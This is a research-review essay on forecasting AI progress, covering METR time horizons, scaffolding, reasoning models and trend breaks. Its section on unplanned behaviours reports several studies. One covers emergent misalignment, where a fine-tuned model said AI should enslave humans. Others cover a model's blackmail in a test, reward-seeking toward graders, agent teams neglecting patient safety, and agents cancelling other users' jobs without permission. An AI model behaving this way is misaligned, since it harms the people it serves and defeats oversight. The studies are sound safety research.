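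The task lengths, which are based on how long people take, are a weak point. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix faults in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. A two-hour task is therefore closer to two hours' work for a new employee than for an experienced one. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, expanded the set to 228 tasks, but people had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions. Researchers or experts estimated the lengths of the other 26. METR (2026) later calculated that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

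A model's estimated horizon can also fall when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours. When METR counted all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the estimate fell to 9 hours because the fitted curve became steeper. The steeper curve also almost doubled the 80% horizon. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowered the 50% horizon too, to about 7 hours.

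Each tenfold increase in AI's time horizon may not reflect the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

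The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in those times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and by November it had added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

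### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The assumption of independent steps can also be tested with METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. If so, the 50% horizon is a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

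Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, close to the quarter measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes or less.

People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so at a constant rate they would have less than a 1% chance of completing 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but noted that combining results from people of different abilities could produce the same result.

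In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate after seeing a new analysis of METR's data. It used a more flexible curve:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls during a task if k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, an agent has a 35% chance of success on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% if the failure rate were constant. On a task a tenth as long as that horizon, its chance is 84% instead of 93%. This curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20, so nobody can say with much confidence what length of task an agent can do reliably.

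The failure rate across many tasks can fall over time even if the rate within each task stays constant. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten. The overall failure rate falls from 28% in the first hour to 22% in the second and 16% in the third, because mostly the easier tasks remain. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this more generally. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with a constant failure rate on every task, or even a rising one. GPT-5's results show that such differences are large.

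In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the opening steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause much of the effect. Forecasters therefore can't predict success on long tasks just by multiplying the accuracy measured on short ones.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with limited resources or changing conditions, than on cleaner tasks of the same length. However, scores on both kinds of task rose at a similar rate.

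Code can also pass automatic tests without being good enough to use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 real tasks on which agents often wrote working code that had poor formatting, too few tests or other faults. METR (2026) had software maintainers review agents' solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder, four maintainers reviewed 296 contributions and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. Some of these rejections were due to strict reviewing. LeadDev reports that the reviewers approved only 68% of human-written solutions already known to be good.

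METR's tasks from November 2026 include some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to calculate that METR-style estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times too long for OpenAI's real work and 41 times too long for Google's. But Naam derived the METR-style estimates from an index of many benchmarks instead of running METR's tasks. Employees also choose which tasks to give an agent, and some of those tasks may be impossible. The comparison is good evidence that horizons on tidy tasks overstate what agents do at work, but weak evidence for any particular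 ratio.

### Gains after training

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe how scaffolding takes a model through a repeated cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the agent finishes the task.

Prompting, tools and scaffolding overcome different obstacles. A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so prompting it to reason step by step gives it more computation and lets it build on earlier results. A calculator does the steps the model might get wrong. Scaffolding can return an error message to the model and let it try again.

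Developers can also spend more computation on each question by having a model attempt it several times. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts give a 64% chance that at least one is right. This helps only if someone can recognise the right answer. Taking the most common answer, as Google did with Minerva, doesn't require a separate check, but it only slightly increased the length of the tasks that models could complete in Sinha's experiments. OpenAI took the approach much further with the Millennium problems.

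In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed five groups of methods for improving a trained model: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among solutions, and generating new training data. They estimated that, for most methods, getting the same improvement from extra training would have taken more than 5 times as much training compute, and for some, more than 20 times. Fine-tuning a model to use a method typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These estimates come from published results for older models. The methods may also overlap, so multiplying their gains together could greatly exaggerate the total.

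METR has since compared results more directly by keeping the model fixed and changing only the software around it. In January 2026 it compared its older system, Vivaria, with a widely used one called Inspect on the same tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon with Vivaria | 50% horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
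| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The differences were small compared with the margins of error, though GPT-4o and o3 succeeded significantly more often with Vivaria. Switching between good general-purpose scaffolds therefore seems to matter much less than switching models. The comparison doesn't show how much worse a model would do without tools, or how much better it might do with scaffolding designed for a particular project.

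### How reasoning models changed the forecast

Prompting a model to reason helps only as far as the model already reasons well, but reinforcement learning can improve the reasoning itself. The model writes out its reasoning on a problem whose answer a program can check. Training then makes the choices that led to correct answers more likely. Developers don't need people to write example solutions, so they can train on tasks where those would be too expensive.

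Forecasts based on pre-training compute left out the gains from later training and longer thinking. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as its ordinary V3, so a scaling law for pre-training would give both the same loss. Sinha and colleagues tested how many numbers each could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. V3 managed only a few when it had to answer directly, while R1 managed more than 100. OpenAI's GPT-5, also a reasoning model, managed 2,176. R1's reinforcement learning doesn't account for the whole gap between V3 and R1, because ordinary models also did much better when they could write out their working.

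The reasoning versions of Qwen3 also stopped repeating their own mistakes. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of continuing a pattern of wrong answers. It may also help that they discard their earlier working and approach each turn afresh, since ordinary models did better without the earlier turns.

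Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answers, so it should produce the fastest progress in mathematics and programming, where forecasters made some of their largest misses in 2025 and 2026. METR's original tasks also have checkable answers, so its time horizons measure agents on the kind of work where reinforcement learning helps most.

### Splitting long projects

AI may not need a much longer time horizon to do much longer projects. Cotra argues that the longer a human project is, the more easily people can divide it. Several people can't usefully split an hour-long bug fix, because each step depends on the one before. A simple game that takes a day to write has parts, but they keep affecting one another. A month-long software project often benefits from a written plan and separate assignments, and teams nearly always divide projects that take years. A mathematician's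 year of work on a single hard conjecture may be an exception.

If this holds in general, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would plan and assign the work, others would do it, and all would keep records so that none needed to remember the whole project. METR defines tasks in a similar way, counting 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

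Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a project benefit from understanding its wider purpose, which written assignments don't fully capture. Dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs this understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and persistent enough to write far more documentation than a human team would. Working from unusually precise specifications, they have already written a web browser and a compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, since extra people don't help much with work that nobody can divide.

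The experiments on long tasks give some support for splitting them into parts. Zhao's models did the same steps more accurately when the task was shorter, and Sinha's models did better without a record of their earlier mistakes. An agent that starts each part afresh may benefit in both ways, although groups of agents can also behave in ways nobody planned.

Cotra's condition that agents do the tasks "consistently" is demanding. A year of one person's work is about 2,000 hours, or 25 parts of 80 hours each. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each part and every part must work, its chance of finishing is about one in 33 million. If someone can reliably spot failed parts, and each new attempt also has a 50% chance, allowing up to ten attempts per part raises the chance of finishing to about 98%. But new attempts don't help with parts that the agent always fails, and GPT-5 always failed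 about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. Automatic tests also miss many faults that a maintainer would notice. The amount of long work agents can finish may therefore depend on both their time horizon and how well people or other agents can check each part.

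## Which abilities and behaviours appeared without being trained for?

Most of the surprises so far concerned timing or degree. In other cases, AI developed a skill or habit that its developers had not trained it to have, and usually nobody had made a forecast about it.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated players learned hide-and-seek by reinforcement learning. The hiders gained a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' points were the reverse. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Players could push boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they earned no points for doing so.

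| Games played (approximate) | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Early in training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps far away from the fort |
| 380 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the fort |
| 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

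Each new strategy pushed the other team to counter it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the first four stages didn't surprise the researchers, who had predicted the chasing, the hiding and the forts. They thought the game would develop no further.

The fifth strategy, "box surfing", did surprise them. The simulator let players push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground, so a seeker could climb a locked ramp, step onto a box, hold on to it and slide across the arena with it. OpenAI described some strategies as ones "we did not know our environment supported". Packt Hub lists others that exploited the simulated physics. Some hiders pushed ramps out of the arena, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a ramp from the right angle.

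Someone watching only the scores would have missed some of the new skills. The hiders' average score kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all. Which skills appeared also depended on computing power. When the researchers used much less experience for each training update, the players never got as far as locking away the ramps.

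These skills were narrow. The researchers tested the trained players on five new tasks. On three, the players did slightly better than networks that had not played hide-and-seek. On a task that required building a shelter, they learned slightly more slowly than a network starting from scratch, even though they had built forts in millions of games. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist outside the project, asked in Quanta whether the result should surprise anyone after AI's successes in the video games Dota and StarCraft.

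### Insecure code and harmful answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and received code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

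Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so the cause wasn't fine-tuning on code in general. The effect also disappeared when the researchers kept the insecure code but had the users in the training data request it for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about the intention behind the answers as well as the flaws in them. The model trained on insecure code also behaved differently from models that others had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

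Later researchers have looked for what determines how far the harm spreads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the harm as broad but uneven, because a model may answer some questions harmfully and others normally. Before the narrow fine-tuning, they recorded the activity inside models reading each test question. From this activity alone, they could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards, so where the harm appears depends partly on what the model was like before fine-tuning.

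Zhang and colleagues also compared how fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity on training examples and on unrelated test questions. The two changes overlapped moderately or strongly, which suggests that fine-tuning on a narrow task shifts something the model uses much more widely. The team tried different learning schedules for one of the narrow tasks, to see whether a model could learn it without the broader harm. They found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned.

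A possible explanation is the "persona selection model", which treats training as a search for the kind of assistant that would have written the training answers. An assistant that slips security flaws into a beginner's program is probably malicious in other ways, but one that supplies them for a class is just being helpful. This would explain the results of the control conditions, though other explanations may fit too.

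*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists this idea among seven hypotheses about a related problem. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by another model, the "teacher". Deleting bad examples from those answers often works surprisingly poorly as a way to prevent bad traits. One version of Google's Gemini was confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. For certain small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not.

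Another of their hypotheses is "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a teacher model's traits from examples unrelated to those traits. This can happen when both models started training from the same values. Engels and Nanda call such generalisation "spooky" and do not know which examples cause the traits to spread. Even a developer who reads all the training data may therefore be unable to predict what a model will learn from it.

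### Hacking skill in Claude Mythos

The case with the largest practical consequences is Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in 2026. Anthropic's system card, its report on the model's tests, describes "a striking leap" on many benchmarks over the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Because the model was skilled at finding weaknesses in software, Anthropic restricted it to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their own code before such a model became widely available.

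According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its skill at them arose from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. This is plausible because hacking combines those skills. An attacker has to read a program's code, work out how it could fail, write an attack and keep revising it until it works, so moderate gains in each skill can add up to a large gain in hacking ability.

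The model could have learned about security without being trained on security tasks. Programmers discuss vulnerabilities all over the public web, and a model trained on code will have seen many fixes for them. Outsiders can't inspect the training data to see how clearly Anthropic separated security from ordinary programming, which also involves finding faults.

Forecasters had already considered this ability. Steinhardt named hacking as a possible emergent behaviour in 2021, and AI Digest's participants forecast scores on a hacking benchmark, though their median was 20 points too low. So they were surprised mostly by how good a general model became at hacking without special training.

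### Teams that overlook safety

An AI model can also behave differently in a group than alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same software projects to single agents and to teams of nine. In each team, a project manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, which could not message each other. All nine ran on the same Claude model.

One project was a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that the instructions described as fatal if missed. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be:

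(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents had to choose between safety and cost. In the second project, they built a news recommender and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams' safety scores were than those of single agents.

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
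| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one project and the smallest on the other. No one could have predicted how a team would behave on one project from testing the model by itself, or from testing a team only on the other project.

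Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Another Claude model read the records of the sepsis runs and noted whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams tested less often, noticed harm less often and, at least with Mythos Preview, were less likely to try to fix it when they did. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours.

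This is good evidence, with two weaknesses. The model that read the records had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. The three behaviours also explained much less of the gap on the news recommender, and Opus 4.7 was the only model for which they consistently explained any of it.

The researchers tried many obvious remedies that did not work reliably, including adding a group chat, having agents review each other's work, and telling reviewers to look for safety problems. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anyone's code, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined this with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements. On the sepsis project, the combination raised a team's score by 32 points on average.

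The researchers also tested agents that wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical requests such as evading sanctions. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote clearly less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. For most of the newer models, the difference between teams and single agents was smaller. All these results come from Claude models. The two software projects were designed so that more safety meant less of something else, so a low safety score there reflects a different choice about that trade-off as well as carelessness.

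### Agents that serve different people

In the teams above, every agent worked towards the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each worked for a different person and had to share a scarce resource. It compared these teams with a single agent that received everyone's requests. The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

| What the users shared | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each, able to communicate |
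|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget for AI computing | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with patients' details spread over several calls | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |

In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

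With the computing budget, many agents in large teams never did anything. The share of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. The GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a forecaster who looked only at the group's score would have missed behaviour that users would object to.

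Communication also had mixed effects. Without it, the Opus 5 teams achieved only 7% of the best value with the computing budget. At the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without messages and 70% with them. Missing information was usually not the problem, since some agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of these agents' failures when details arrived over several calls.

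For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first. With four or eight users, teams with a leader did better than the single agent. At the clinic, the best remedy was a set of instructions that included booking urgent patients the same day and acting on information from relatives. These raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent without the instructions. The original gap therefore came partly from unstated priorities and was not an unavoidable result of using many agents.

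### Why a trait spreads during training

Reinforcement learning can also make a behaviour common even though nobody chose to reward it. If a model sometimes thinks about how its work will be graded, and earns slightly more reward when it does, training will make such thinking more frequent. Researchers call a model that habitually does this a reward-seeker.

A simple equation from evolutionary biology shows the basic process:

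dp/dt = p × (1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀)

Here p is the share of attempts that show the trait, t is training time, and r₁ and r₀ are the average rewards with and without it. If the trait starts in 1% of attempts and earns 0.1 more reward, it takes about 46 units of time to reach 50%. Halfway through that period, it has reached only 9%. A constant advantage can therefore look like a late, sudden change. If p starts at exactly zero, the trait never spreads.

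*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, builds a similar toy model. It adds the assumptions that a model improves most at the approaches it uses most, and that practice on one training task can help with others. If each task gets 1,000 attempts, a trick that works on only one task gets at most 1,000 attempts of practice, however many tasks there are. Thinking about the grader can be useful on every task, so with 1,000 tasks it could get up to a million. The post therefore proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, as long as seeking reward gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. If so, developers who add new kinds of tasks to make a model more capable may also make it more of a reward-seeker.

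In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations published a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare them. The team reports that the framework held up in tests on several training set-ups and models. They want to find which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can deal with the cause.

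The evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined four versions of o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. It used invented documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. But a course project by vigji, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so the second result doesn't refute the first, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a measurable reward-seeker.

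The toy model is also open to objections. It treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that learning to do a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeker do it. One reader pointed out that thinking about the grader takes effort, which could make it a worse strategy than getting better at the task. Another noted that many harmless skills, such as arithmetic, also transfer well between tasks. Varied training might strengthen those skills instead of reward-seeking.

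### Unforeseeable, or only unforecast?

People had described several of these behaviours in general terms years before they appeared. Cotra wrote about reward-seeking in 2022, as did the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in 2023. Psychologists had studied diffusion of responsibility in people since the 1960s, and Shen and colleagues had found a safety gap between AI teams and single agents earlier in 2026. Baker's team cites a paper in which researchers collected many anecdotes of simulated creatures exploiting flaws in their surroundings.

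A general prediction is much easier to get right than a specific one. Suppose a simulator has 40 flaws, and players have an independent 5% chance of discovering each one. A forecaster would be right to bet against the discovery of any particular flaw, but the chance that players discover at least one is 87%. OpenAI's researchers could have predicted box surfing if they had studied the movement rule closely enough. They had no reason to single out that rule, but they could have assigned a high probability to players finding some exploit the researchers had not thought of.

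An earlier description of a behaviour doesn't prove that experts expected it. Theorists have described many possible behaviours, usually without probabilities or dates. As with forecasts, their record includes the failures, such as the predicted behaviour that a test on Olmo 3 did not find.

Emergent misalignment is the best candidate for a behaviour that was unforeseeable in practice. Even someone who knew that fine-tuning can have side effects would not have expected that training a model on insecure code would make it hostile towards humans, or that changing the users' requests would prevent this. Zhang's results suggest that researchers may learn to predict which answers will turn harmful, but only because they now know to look for the effect.

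## Why has the pace of progress itself changed?

A forecaster who can't predict which abilities will appear can still extend a trend, such as the growth of METR's time horizons. This works only while the slope stays the same, and the slopes of several trends have changed since 2024. A one-hour time horizon that doubles every seven months reaches about 11 hours after two years, while one that doubles every 3.6 months reaches about 100 hours.

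### Time horizons

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues at METR estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR repeated the calculation with its expanded set of tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, expanded 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
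| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth was faster in the later periods on both sets of tasks, so the new tasks can't fully explain the increase in pace. They did make the recent trend steeper, because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR had not run models from before 2023 on the new tasks and used those models' old results in the first row.

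A trend fitted to only a year or two of data can change a lot when a few models are added. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. He had seen fairly good arguments that much more reinforcement learning would bring an eight-hour horizon by then. It hadn't, and he judged that progress was only about 50% faster than its historical rate. Five months later, with a few more models included, METR's estimates for roughly the same years showed much faster doubling.

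In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues used a new set of much longer tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. This is longer than January's 89 days, so it is not evidence that the growth of time horizons sped up again during 2026, but it doesn't establish a slowdown either, because the tasks were different. The safer conclusion is that the recent pace has been nearly twice the long-run average.

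The choice of tasks also affects how accurate a forecast looks. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks, close to Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. Cotra had started from the old trend, which gave slightly less than 20 hours, and added a little in case the faster pace was real. But her forecast was for the older tasks, so the close match doesn't show that she was right.

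Errors in the estimated task lengths could exaggerate the acceleration. Many of the tasks that appear longest probably do so because their lengths were overestimated, which would inflate the newest models' horizons. METR calculated in March 2026 that correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A 30% reduction would lengthen the doubling time by only about 9%. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is about six and a half doublings, and cutting the last figure by 30% would remove about half a doubling.

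ErnestScribbler identifies a bias that could matter more, though he had no data to test it. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. True progress would then be faster than the published trend.

### Epoch AI's index

Individual benchmarks saturate too quickly to reveal a change of pace over several years, so the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) examined this index, METR's time horizons and two other indexes, one built from mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code.

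The mathematics index shows how researchers can compare models across tests of different difficulty. It assumes that:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. On a question where a is 1, raising θ by 1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, whatever the model's starting level. A steady rise in the index therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor in each period, and "acceleration" means that this factor has grown.

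Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each of four measures, then checked how well they predicted the next six months. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, a pair of straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so these data can't show whether the pace has settled at a new rate or is still increasing.

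WeirdML was the only measure that a single straight line fit best. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect. The other three measures mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work.

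### The break in OpenAI's loss

Pre-training loss had seemed more dependable than any of these measures, but the line Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's record becomes about seven times as steep in February 2026. METR later gave a range of roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

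If compute grows by a constant factor each year, a scaling law predicts that the loss will fall more and more slowly. With fourfold growth and an exponent of 0.05, the avoidable part of the loss shrinks by about 7% a year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. For scale alone to make the loss fall seven times as fast, compute would have to start growing about 16,000-fold (4⁷) a year. OpenAI must therefore have improved its methods or data, or its earlier progress must have been unusually slow.

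Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's pre-training progress had been slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. If gw is right, the recent steep part of the trend includes a backlog of delayed improvements and should flatten once OpenAI has used them up. gw offers this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to be certain of it.

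Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), provides a partial check. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's stayed fairly flat. This suggests that the speedup wasn't only OpenAI catching up, and that the sevenfold figure is a poor guide to the industry as a whole. The companies measured loss on different text, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

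The measurement may be flawed. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges it has only a small amount of held-out text. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. That change came too early to cause a break in 2026, but it could have hidden some earlier progress, making the first part of the line too flat.

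Loss and measured ability have also changed pace at different times. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which the loss doesn't reflect. In 2026, by contrast, there was a break in OpenAI's loss, but three METR researchers found no matching break in Epoch's index or METR's own capability index, according to Techkoll.

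The three researchers suggest that some models use extra output, such as long reasoning, better than others, and that using it better can raise test scores even when the loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have gained more from this in some years and more from pre-training in others. METR published this as a hypothesis, with less review than its full reports receive. Whatever the reason, a forecaster would have had to track the capability indexes to see the acceleration of 2024 and OpenAI's loss to see the change in pre-training in 2026.

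### Reasoning models and spending

Reasoning models are the best-supported explanation for the acceleration that began in 2024, because the timing fits and the gains were largest in subjects where answers can be checked. Epoch AI cautions that, within a few months, companies did more reinforcement learning, models began to write out long reasoning, and developers used more computation for each answer. The overall record doesn't show how much each change contributed.

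Gains from scaling up reinforcement learning could slow down. When it takes 1% of a company's training compute, a tenfold increase adds little to the total. When it takes half, a tenfold increase requires more than five times as much total compute. A forecaster who extends the trend from the years when the share was small assumes that companies will keep finding either much more compute or better ways to use it.

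AI companies' revenue has also been growing faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 it covers. More revenue lets companies buy more computing power, which they can use to train better models.

However, total revenue can grow at a rising rate even if no company's growth rate rises. Todd explains that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth rose as Anthropic became a larger share. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, then 4.9-fold and 6.4-fold in the next two. A forecaster who projected each company separately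 would have predicted this acceleration, which a curve fitted to the total would have missed.

### AI doing AI research

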